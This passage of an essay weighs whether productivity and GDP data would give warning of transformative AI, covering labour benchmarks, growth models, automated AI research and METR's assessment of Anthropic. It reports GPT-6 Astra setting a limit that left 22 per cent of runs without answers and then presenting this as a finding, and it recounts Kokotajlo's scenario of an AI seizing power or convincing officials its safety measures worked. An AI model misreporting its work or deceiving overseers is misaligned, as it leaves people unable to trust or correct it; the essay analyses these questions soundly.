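*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the most direct test of replacement. AI systems attempt real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, so the index does not count a draft that would have saved a person half the work.

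The best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Fable 5. By November, the best score had risen to 41.3 per cent, for Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

Part of the rise may come from a better test setup. For the July results, each system had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. But clients could use the same setup, so the results still show what AI could do for them.

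This is strong evidence against premise 2 for work of this kind. In October 2025, a client who wanted finished projects would have found AI almost useless, and would have been very wrong to expect the same over the next year. AI may have been helping freelancers with parts of their projects throughout, as the sceptics would expect.

The index also casts doubt on Barak's two-year calculation, which assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful at tasks that take professionals longer. Models could do some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some quick tasks, such as transcribing music. The last tasks in a job to be automated may therefore be short ones that AI happens to be bad at, and it is hard to predict when it will learn them.

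Completing a project is also only part of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tests like this one use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want. The same warning applies to the best model's score of 75.5 per cent on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, legal and consulting tasks that take several hours (Mercor, *APEX Benchmarks*).

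Models do worse on the ordinary work of one organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements. The researchers count this as failure because someone would have to find and fix the faults. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those newer models met the standard for an employee.

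Epoch's researchers now partly automate one task, making basic charts, in their daily work. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so they also removed the task from the test. Hong and colleagues expect AI's economic impact to grow as AI becomes able to do more tasks this reliably.

AI still mostly assists programmers rather than replacing them, but it does so on a large scale. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, reports that OpenAI's coding agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. If that effort were as valuable as a person's and took no time to supervise, the company would produce 4.1 times as much per human workday, and AI would be doing 76 per cent of the job. The real gain is probably much smaller, since people still have to direct the agents and check their work, and the agents do some work that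 nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Driverless taxis show the difference between assistance and replacement most clearly. A car that can handle 99 per cent of journeys but needs a safety driver on board saves no labour, because the driver has to be there for the whole shift. Once the car can do without a driver, the number of cars limits the service, rather than the number of drivers. Companies already run such taxis in several cities, but to expand they have to build more cars and get permission for each new area. Uber warns that driverless taxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

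The market for freelance work had changed only modestly by early 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' education and ratings, and more to their price. Some work is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours.

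The 7 per cent fall is about what one would expect from models that could complete only a few per cent of projects, as the best could in early 2026. It is not evidence about the effect of models that can complete 41 per cent. If models do as well for clients as they do on the Remote Labor Index, demand for human freelancers in that kind of work should fall much further in 2027, unless lower prices lead clients to commission many more projects. If demand hardly falls, finding clients and working out what they want is probably a larger part of the job than the index reflects.

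## Whether economy-wide gains would arrive suddenly

Within one job, most of the gain from AI can come at the end, when no human work is left. If the whole economy worked like that, premise 2 would fail, because AI could be close to transforming the economy while adding little to output. The results from growth theory are more mixed and depend on how well tasks substitute for one another and how fast AI takes them over.

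### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative costs change. If one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, an elasticity of 2 means firms use about 20 per cent more of it relative to the other, while an elasticity of 0.3 means they use only about 3 per cent more.

Butter and margarine have a high elasticity of substitution because a cook can use either. Cooking restaurant meals and serving them have a low one, because a restaurant that could cook unlimited meals for nothing would still sell only as many as its waiters could carry. If the elasticity between tasks is 1 or more, unlimited output from one task is enough to make total output unlimited. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit total output.

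In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They argue that this number can't be higher than the elasticity between capital and labour. Most estimates of that elasticity are below 1, and one review of the literature puts the average at 0.3. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. The number isn't settled, since Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some published estimates are above 1.

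### What free tasks add to output

The effect of making tasks free is easiest to see with an elasticity of 0.5. Divide all tasks into two groups with outputs Y₁ and Y₂. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂

where a and b are constants, and each term's share of the total equals that group's share of spending. Suppose AI makes the first group free and unlimited. Y₁ becomes infinite, so a/Y₁ falls to zero. If that group accounted for a third of spending, 1/Y falls by a third and output rises to 1.5 times its old level. It can't rise any further, because the second term is still there.

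For any elasticity σ below 1, and any share of spending s on the tasks that become free, the same steps give Jones and Tonetti's formula:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if everyone who used to do the free tasks stayed idle. If those workers and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, the exponent in the formula rises to 1/(1 − σ). A real economy would probably start near the lower figure and approach the higher one as people found new jobs. The table uses an elasticity of 0.3.

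| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output if released workers and equipment stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.9% | +2.9% |
| 10% | +5% | +16% |
| One-third | +19% | +78% |
| 50% | +35% | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | about 720 times |

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so even free and unlimited software would add only 1 to 3 per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Making that work free would produce a large one-time gain, which would add 2 to 6 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years.

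The results are sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. At 0.75, making a third of the economy's output free to produce would more than triple total output, even if the workers this released stayed idle.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

To judge how fast AI might take over tasks, Jones and Tonetti first looked at past automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and in private business as a whole, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

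In Jones and Tonetti's account, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so switching doesn't change its costs. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023.

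AI can replace workers before measured productivity rises much. For example, a call centre that replaces its staff with AI that costs almost as much will barely affect that year's productivity statistics, even though AI now does the whole job.

The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If firms really automated tasks at half the rate it reported, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. Research consists of tasks too, so automation produces more ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. They run the simulation at two speeds:

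- If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been on the old trend.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

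In the slow case, productivity data are of little help in predicting growth in the distant future. Growth eventually explodes if machines can eventually do everything, but if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. These two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

The fast case doesn't fit the data so far. US output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is probably too far below the fast case's 4.2 per cent to be due to chance. A similar acceleration starting a few years later is still possible. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

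### Why GATE grows so much faster

Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), also allows for bottlenecks but produces much faster growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes Epoch's finding that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. With the model's default settings, world economic growth reaches 30 per cent a year by 2035.

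That is compatible with the table above, which gives the size of a gain but not the time it takes. Suppose AI goes from doing 30 per cent of tasks to 40 per cent, at no cost, and the released workers all find equally productive work. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 25 per cent. AI would add about 25 points to growth if this happened in one year, but only a little over 2 points a year if it took ten.

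The two models differ mainly in what sets the pace. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, machines improve as ideas accumulate, at rates taken from history, and the economy always invests 20 per cent of its output. In GATE, the pace depends on computing power. Investment buys chips and research, which let AI do more tasks, with more copies working on each one. The extra output then funds more investment. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, solely to maximize people's consumption over time, and in the basic version knows in advance how well AI will work.

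Such a planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, according to Cunningham's summary. That is close to the entire output of the United States and far more than real investors spent. Investors don't know whether the next generation of models will pay for itself, and they can't collect all the benefits if it does. Erdil and colleagues offer optional settings that account for both problems and slow investment.

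GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and any difference between mental and physical tasks, which probably makes automation too easy in the model. It also omits all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which makes its growth figures too low. Cunningham quotes another GATE result of 12 per cent growth with 40 per cent of tasks automated, so the headline figure depends on the model's settings. Erdil himself said he did not expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

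### Moll and Imas's conditions and the bet

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits an explosion. If machines can replace labour, the economy can build more machines instead of running short of workers, and they show that an undergraduate textbook model then produces explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. They doubt that it will happen soon because it requires five conditions to hold together:

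- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the same as the elasticity argument. Suppose AI cuts the price of legal drafting by 90 per cent and clients order three times as much. Spending on drafting falls by 70 per cent, so another tripling would add much less to GDP growth than the first.

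Multiplying the probabilities of the five doubtful conditions as if they were independent would make the explosion look less likely than it is, because the conditions tend to hold together. AI that could automate most work quickly could probably automate much of research too.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how much richer people will become instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles an economy in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 per cent a year makes it ten times as large. Many people who casually predict double-digit growth might hesitate to predict a tenfold rise in income. The comparison is a useful check on intuition, but it is not evidence about what AI can do.

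Moll and Andrew Ho have bet against explosive growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They pay $240,000 if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its highest level of a year or more earlier. Otherwise, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen pay $60,000. Growth is measured from the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession can't win the bet.

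At those odds the two sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. That is not quite either side's estimate, since each presumably thinks the odds favour it, and $40,000 may matter less to a winner in a much richer world. The bet's growth threshold is far above the 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Moll would still win the bet if growth reached 12 per cent a year in the early 2030s, even though that would show their essay was wrong.

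### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios in 2026 and 2027

Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the US economy that start from the same estimate for mid-2026 and then diverge. They judge that AI is relevant to 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people use it about 10 per cent of the time they do those tasks. So AI is involved in about 1.4 per cent of the work.

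| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of work involving AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, start of 2030 | 1.35 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| GDP growth during 2026 | about 2.2% | about 2.7% | just under 4% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | about 2.2% | about 3.3% | 6–7% |
| GDP growth during 2029 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

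Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 per cent a year. The growth rates for 2026 and 2027 are rough because they come from the paper's starting values and simplified equations.

In the extreme scenario, AI would add slightly less than 2 percentage points to growth in 2026, three years before the economy is growing at 15 per cent a year. That is less than the roughly 2.6 points needed to stand out in a single year's productivity figure. During 2027 AI would add 4 to 5 points, which would be hard to miss. In the substantial scenario, AI would add only about 1.3 points in 2027, which would still be too little to stand out.

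Charles Jones worked on both this paper and the one with Tonetti, and both models include bottlenecks, so the gap between 2.5 per cent growth in 2075 and 15 per cent at the end of this decade doesn't reflect a disagreement about whether bottlenecks exist. The extreme scenario assumes that AI's share of the work rises about twentyfold in three and a half years.

The scenario also bears on Moll and Imas's list, because it reaches 15 per cent growth even though faster research adds well under 1 per cent to productivity by 2030. Explosive progress in technology generally may therefore not be necessary for a short burst of very fast growth. But the model takes the rapid improvement in AI itself as given, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, calls self-improving AI a likely requirement. The result also depends on investment. If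 the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the extra GDP in 2030 falls from 32 to 21 per cent.

Anthropic reports that some outside economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

### How much warning the statistics would give

In each of these models, rapid, steady growth in AI's share of the work is enough for the statistics to give little warning, even without a sudden jump. The table assumes that AI does its share for free, that released workers find equally productive jobs, and that the elasticity is 0.3. It shows how many percentage points AI adds to output in each year leading up to one in which it adds 14.

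| Years before AI adds 14 points | AI's share of work doubles every year | AI's share of work grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 9.7 |

If the share grows by 30 per cent a year, a transformation five years away would already be visible, because AI would be adding nearly 3 points a year. The data for 2023 to 2025 rule that out, and the figures for the past year make it very unlikely. If the share doubles every year, AI would add only 0.4 points five years before the transformation, and economists would struggle to see its effect until about two years before. The warning could be even shorter if firms adopt AI when it is barely cheaper than their staff, as Jones and Tonetti's account implies.

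Nobody measures AI's share of the work well enough to tell which column is closer to the truth. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has grown about fivefold in the past year, which suggests that the share is at least doubling each year, but growth may already be slowing. In GATE, the planner spends before the gains arrive, so investment would give much earlier warning. Real investors are more cautious than the planner, so the absence of a $25 trillion building programme is weak evidence that transformative AI is far off.

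Premise 2 therefore holds for the whole economy if AI spreads through it gradually, but not if AI's share of the work at least doubles every year. Today's productivity figures are compatible with an economic transformation in 2031 if AI spreads at that pace. AI should then add about 1.5 points to growth in 2028 and 3 points in 2029. The figures are harder to reconcile with a transformation of the broad economy in 2028. Even with annual doubling, AI should have added about 3 points in 2026, but output per hour grew by only 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter.

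## Whether automated AI research could come before broad gains

Flat productivity is much weaker evidence against a transformation that begins inside a few AI companies, which is the possibility premise 4 rules out.

In this scenario, an AI company trains a model that can do the work of its own researchers and engineers with little human help. Many copies of it develop a better model, which then takes over the research. After several rounds, the company has a system far more capable than anything on sale, while a typical insurer is still adapting its procedures to a chatbot released a year earlier. The more capable system then automates work across the wider economy.

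Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons why AI research might be among the first kinds of work to be automated. It happens almost entirely on computers, and success is often easy to measure. A company that automated it would gain a large lead over its rivals, and AI companies know their own work better than any customer's. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least a million of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

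### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo's essay against using GDP to forecast AI responds to people who told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth. He argues that anyone worried about AI should focus on the "point of no return" instead of growth. This is the point when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI.

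Faster economic growth and a point of no return would each require AI to have certain abilities, and each would follow some time after AI gained them. Kokotajlo sees no reason why the two sets of abilities should arrive together or the two delays should match, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth to come first.

He also suggests why faster economic growth might come second. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction. Faster growth also needs new products, factories and robots, which take years to build, while political and military takeovers can be quick. He cites the European conquests as precedent. Instead of taking over, an AI with harmful aims might only have to convince officials that its safety measures had worked, which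 many respected people would already be telling them.

One objection in the essay is that AI has far more ways to be useful than to seize power, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require AI to take over about 30 per cent of human tasks, which could easily include enough to make a loss of control possible. But 30 per cent is a high threshold, because with the elasticity of 0.3 used in the previous section, making even a tenth of tasks free adds 5 to 16 per cent to output, which would be easy to see if it happened within a year or two. His argument is stronger if AI spreads slowly, or if its makers keep the best systems to themselves.

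Paul Christiano discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and still expected growth to speed up first. He pointed out that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could therefore use a new system to raise output in the months or years before anyone built a much better one.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about how the time between model generations compares with the time firms need to adopt a new model. If a much better model arrives every two years and firms need six months to put it to use, each generation affects the economy before the next appears. But if one arrives every three months and firms need a year, three more generations will appear before the first has had its full effect. The twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue supports Christiano, because it shows that many customers adopt new models within months. Automated research would support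 Kokotajlo, since it could shorten the time between generations without helping hospitals or banks adopt new models any faster.

### What a doubling of research effort buys

How far automated AI research could get ahead of broad gains depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Economists summarise this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles.

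Suppose AI does all the research at a company that buys no more computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

- If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers finish it in the same time.
- If r is 2, it needs only 1.41 times as much research and takes 71 per cent as long.
- If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

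In general:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
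| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1.7 years |

Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, however many AI researchers the company starts with. In reality, r would eventually fall, because there must be some limit to how efficient software can become.

Chan and colleagues report a range for r of 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r is in this range and there are no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. In the table's simpler example, a tenfold rise takes about 19 months if r is 1.9 but four years if r is 1.2.

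Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that software was probably improving faster. The margin may be thin, since Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, which makes r 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Other central estimates that Tadepalli lists range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

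These figures may overstate how much the researchers contributed. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff, but the companies also gave their staff many more computers to experiment on. If some of the progress came from the extra computers, doubling only the number of researchers would achieve less than the figures suggest.

Most such calculations begin after AI has automated all of AI research. Tadepalli's model begins earlier, while people still do some of the tasks. For progress to then accelerate and sustain itself, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly, or those become the bottleneck. The computing power needed to run AI also has to fall quickly, or the company ends up spreading the same computers over more and more tasks. In simulations that vary the inputs across the published evidence, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49 per cent of the time,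 though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast the computing power needed to run AI falls. The acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations where it falls most slowly, but occurs 85 per cent of the time in the fifth where it falls fastest.

### Adding the rest of the economy

Better AI can help engineers design better chips, which let a software company run more AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. They add a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

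Growth in their model becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, simplifies the condition to the economy ultimately getting back more than a dollar of output for every dollar it spends on running AI. The loops can reinforce each other, so growth might become explosive even if software research could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

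In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe. They also find that bottleneck tasks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

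The 5 per cent figure matters for premise 4. If it meant 5 per cent of the whole economy's tasks, making them free would add only 2 to 8 per cent to output by the formula in the previous section. Spread over six years, that is at most about 1.2 percentage points a year, which would be hard to see in the productivity statistics. Very fast growth could therefore follow soon after a small amount of automation in most industries.

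The simulation assumes, rather than shows, that AI can automate all software research. The financial loop also partly supports the sceptics, because AI companies need customers or investors to pay for their computers. But even large AI revenues can be small relative to the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $108 billion a year, which is well under 1 per cent of US GDP.

### Too few computers for too many researchers

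AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and a company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would have no more computers for experiments than before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion in AI progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments, but nobody knows how often the results hold for the largest models.

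More researchers also don't always make research faster, as Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues. If progress rose with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make it only 3.2 times as fast. Some steps wouldn't speed up at all. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the next experiment may depend on the result. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving a model they have already trained.

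Neither limit would necessarily stop AI research from speeding up before the rest of the economy. Most other industries also face delays, often longer ones. But a shortage of computers for experiments could turn an explosion in AI progress lasting months into a slower acceleration lasting many years, which would give broad gains time to appear.

### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, and much less from research. A rough calculation supports them. US total factor productivity (TFP) growth averaged 0.8 per cent a year from 1988 to 2019. Even if research produced all of that growth, and AI doubled the pace of research in every field, annual growth would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that making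 all remote work free would raise output by 19 to 78 per cent.

Most of AI's value could come from broad automation, as Erdil and Barnett say, even if AI research is automated first. Automated AI researchers could add almost nothing to GDP themselves and still build the system that does everybody else's work. Broad automation would then arrive with little warning.

A more serious part of their case is that research takes a wide range of abilities. A good researcher has to choose a promising question, notice when a result looks wrong, and persuade colleagues to give up computer time for an experiment. AI that could do all this could probably do most office jobs as well, and firms would want to buy it. Even then, an AI company could put the model to work on research the same day, while its customers would need months to test it and change their procedures. If research moved fast enough, the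 company might reach transformative AI before its customers caught up. If getting from automated research to transformative AI took five years, other firms would have plenty of time to catch up, and productivity should rise well before transformative AI arrived.

Models that cannot learn on the job might still discover how to build AI that can, though Dwarkesh Patel once thought this unlikely. Inventors often build things that do what they cannot, as when programmers wrote chess software that played better than they did. The weakness would still slow the research, since a model that forgets why an experiment failed may well repeat it. A company can reduce the problem by keeping written records for its models to consult. AI companies already use models with this weakness in their research, so their experience can now provide some evidence on whether such records are enough.

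### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with programmers. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing and the performance of models, including unreleased ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement, an index combining the models' scores on many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that help from AI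 accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The estimated acceleration depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on them may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

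The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. If so, even close observers of public models could have missed an acceleration inside an AI company, and economists studying national output could not have seen it.

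In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's abilities depend on both software and the computers used to train it, so if only software progress has sped up, Cotra reasons, it must be going perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computers for experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour, and making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times the labour today.

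Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to match. But METR's first trial found that programmers could be badly wrong about how much AI helped them, so staff impressions are a poor check. Anthropic's other figures suggest that most of any such gain must come from AI assisting researchers rather than from work it completes largely on its own. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did 26 per cent of the work and gave no help with the rest, each researcher would produce only about 1.35 times as much.

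Cotra's estimate also supports the objection about computers. On those assumptions, ten times the labour has only doubled progress. Going four times as fast as before could take about 49 times the labour, even without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A company might supply that much labour with enough copies of a good model, but this would be a much larger change than the one METR measured.

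### OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's threshold

OpenAI reported similar progress in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggested, because research has many other bottlenecks.

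OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks needed to run finished models.

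OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent doesn't measure the agents' ability alone. The rise overstates the improvement if researchers have learned to avoid work the agents do badly, and understates it if they now trust the agents with harder work. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and doing 46 per cent of short tasks is much less than running a research programme.

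Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

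In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The claim is partly a forecast, and Anthropic was about to sell shares and might benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough. But investors can sue over misleading filings, and the threshold is part of the company's own safety policy, so it also had reasons not to make the claim lightly.

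The evidence from the two companies makes premise 4 unsafe to assume. AI seems to have sped up AI research substantially in a year when its effect on national productivity was too small to identify. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary feedback loop, which AI has had for a long time, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computers. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show a stronger feedback loop, but they don't show that it could sustain itself, because both companies are still adding staff and computers.

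### What national statistics would record

Even a very large improvement in AI research would hardly affect GDP at first. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and AI lets them do ten times as much research. If statisticians valued the extra research at the same rate, it would be worth $18 billion, or about 0.06 per cent of US GDP. In practice they would record almost none of it, because national accounts generally value a company's in-house research by what the company spends on it, and the company would be spending the same amount as before.

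Automated AI research would not show up in revenue either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't sell that computing to anyone. An AI company that moved half its computers from serving customers to doing research could even report lower revenue while its progress sped up, and a sceptic might see the drop as a sign that its models were not very useful.

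Economic statistics would show the spending on data centres, imports of servers and demand for electricity, but these figures would look the same whether the new computers were answering customers' emails or designing the next model. National output would clearly change only after a company released the resulting system and other firms began to use it, or once the system was building things outside the company.

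Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require AI companies to report more direct measures. These include the share of research contributions made by AI, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Some companies now publish some of these measures voluntarily, but each chooses its own, and Anthropic withheld most of what METR considered its best evidence.

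## What forecasters of short timelines expected to see

The best-known forecasters of short timelines said very little about what would happen to productivity or GDP before the end of 2026. Their near-term predictions were about AI companies' revenue, investment and a few kinds of jobs. They expected economic growth to speed up later, after AI had automated AI research. Sceptics assume that anyone with a short timeline should have expected large productivity gains by now, but a null result counts against a view only if the people who hold it predicted something else.

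### Revenue and investment by 2026

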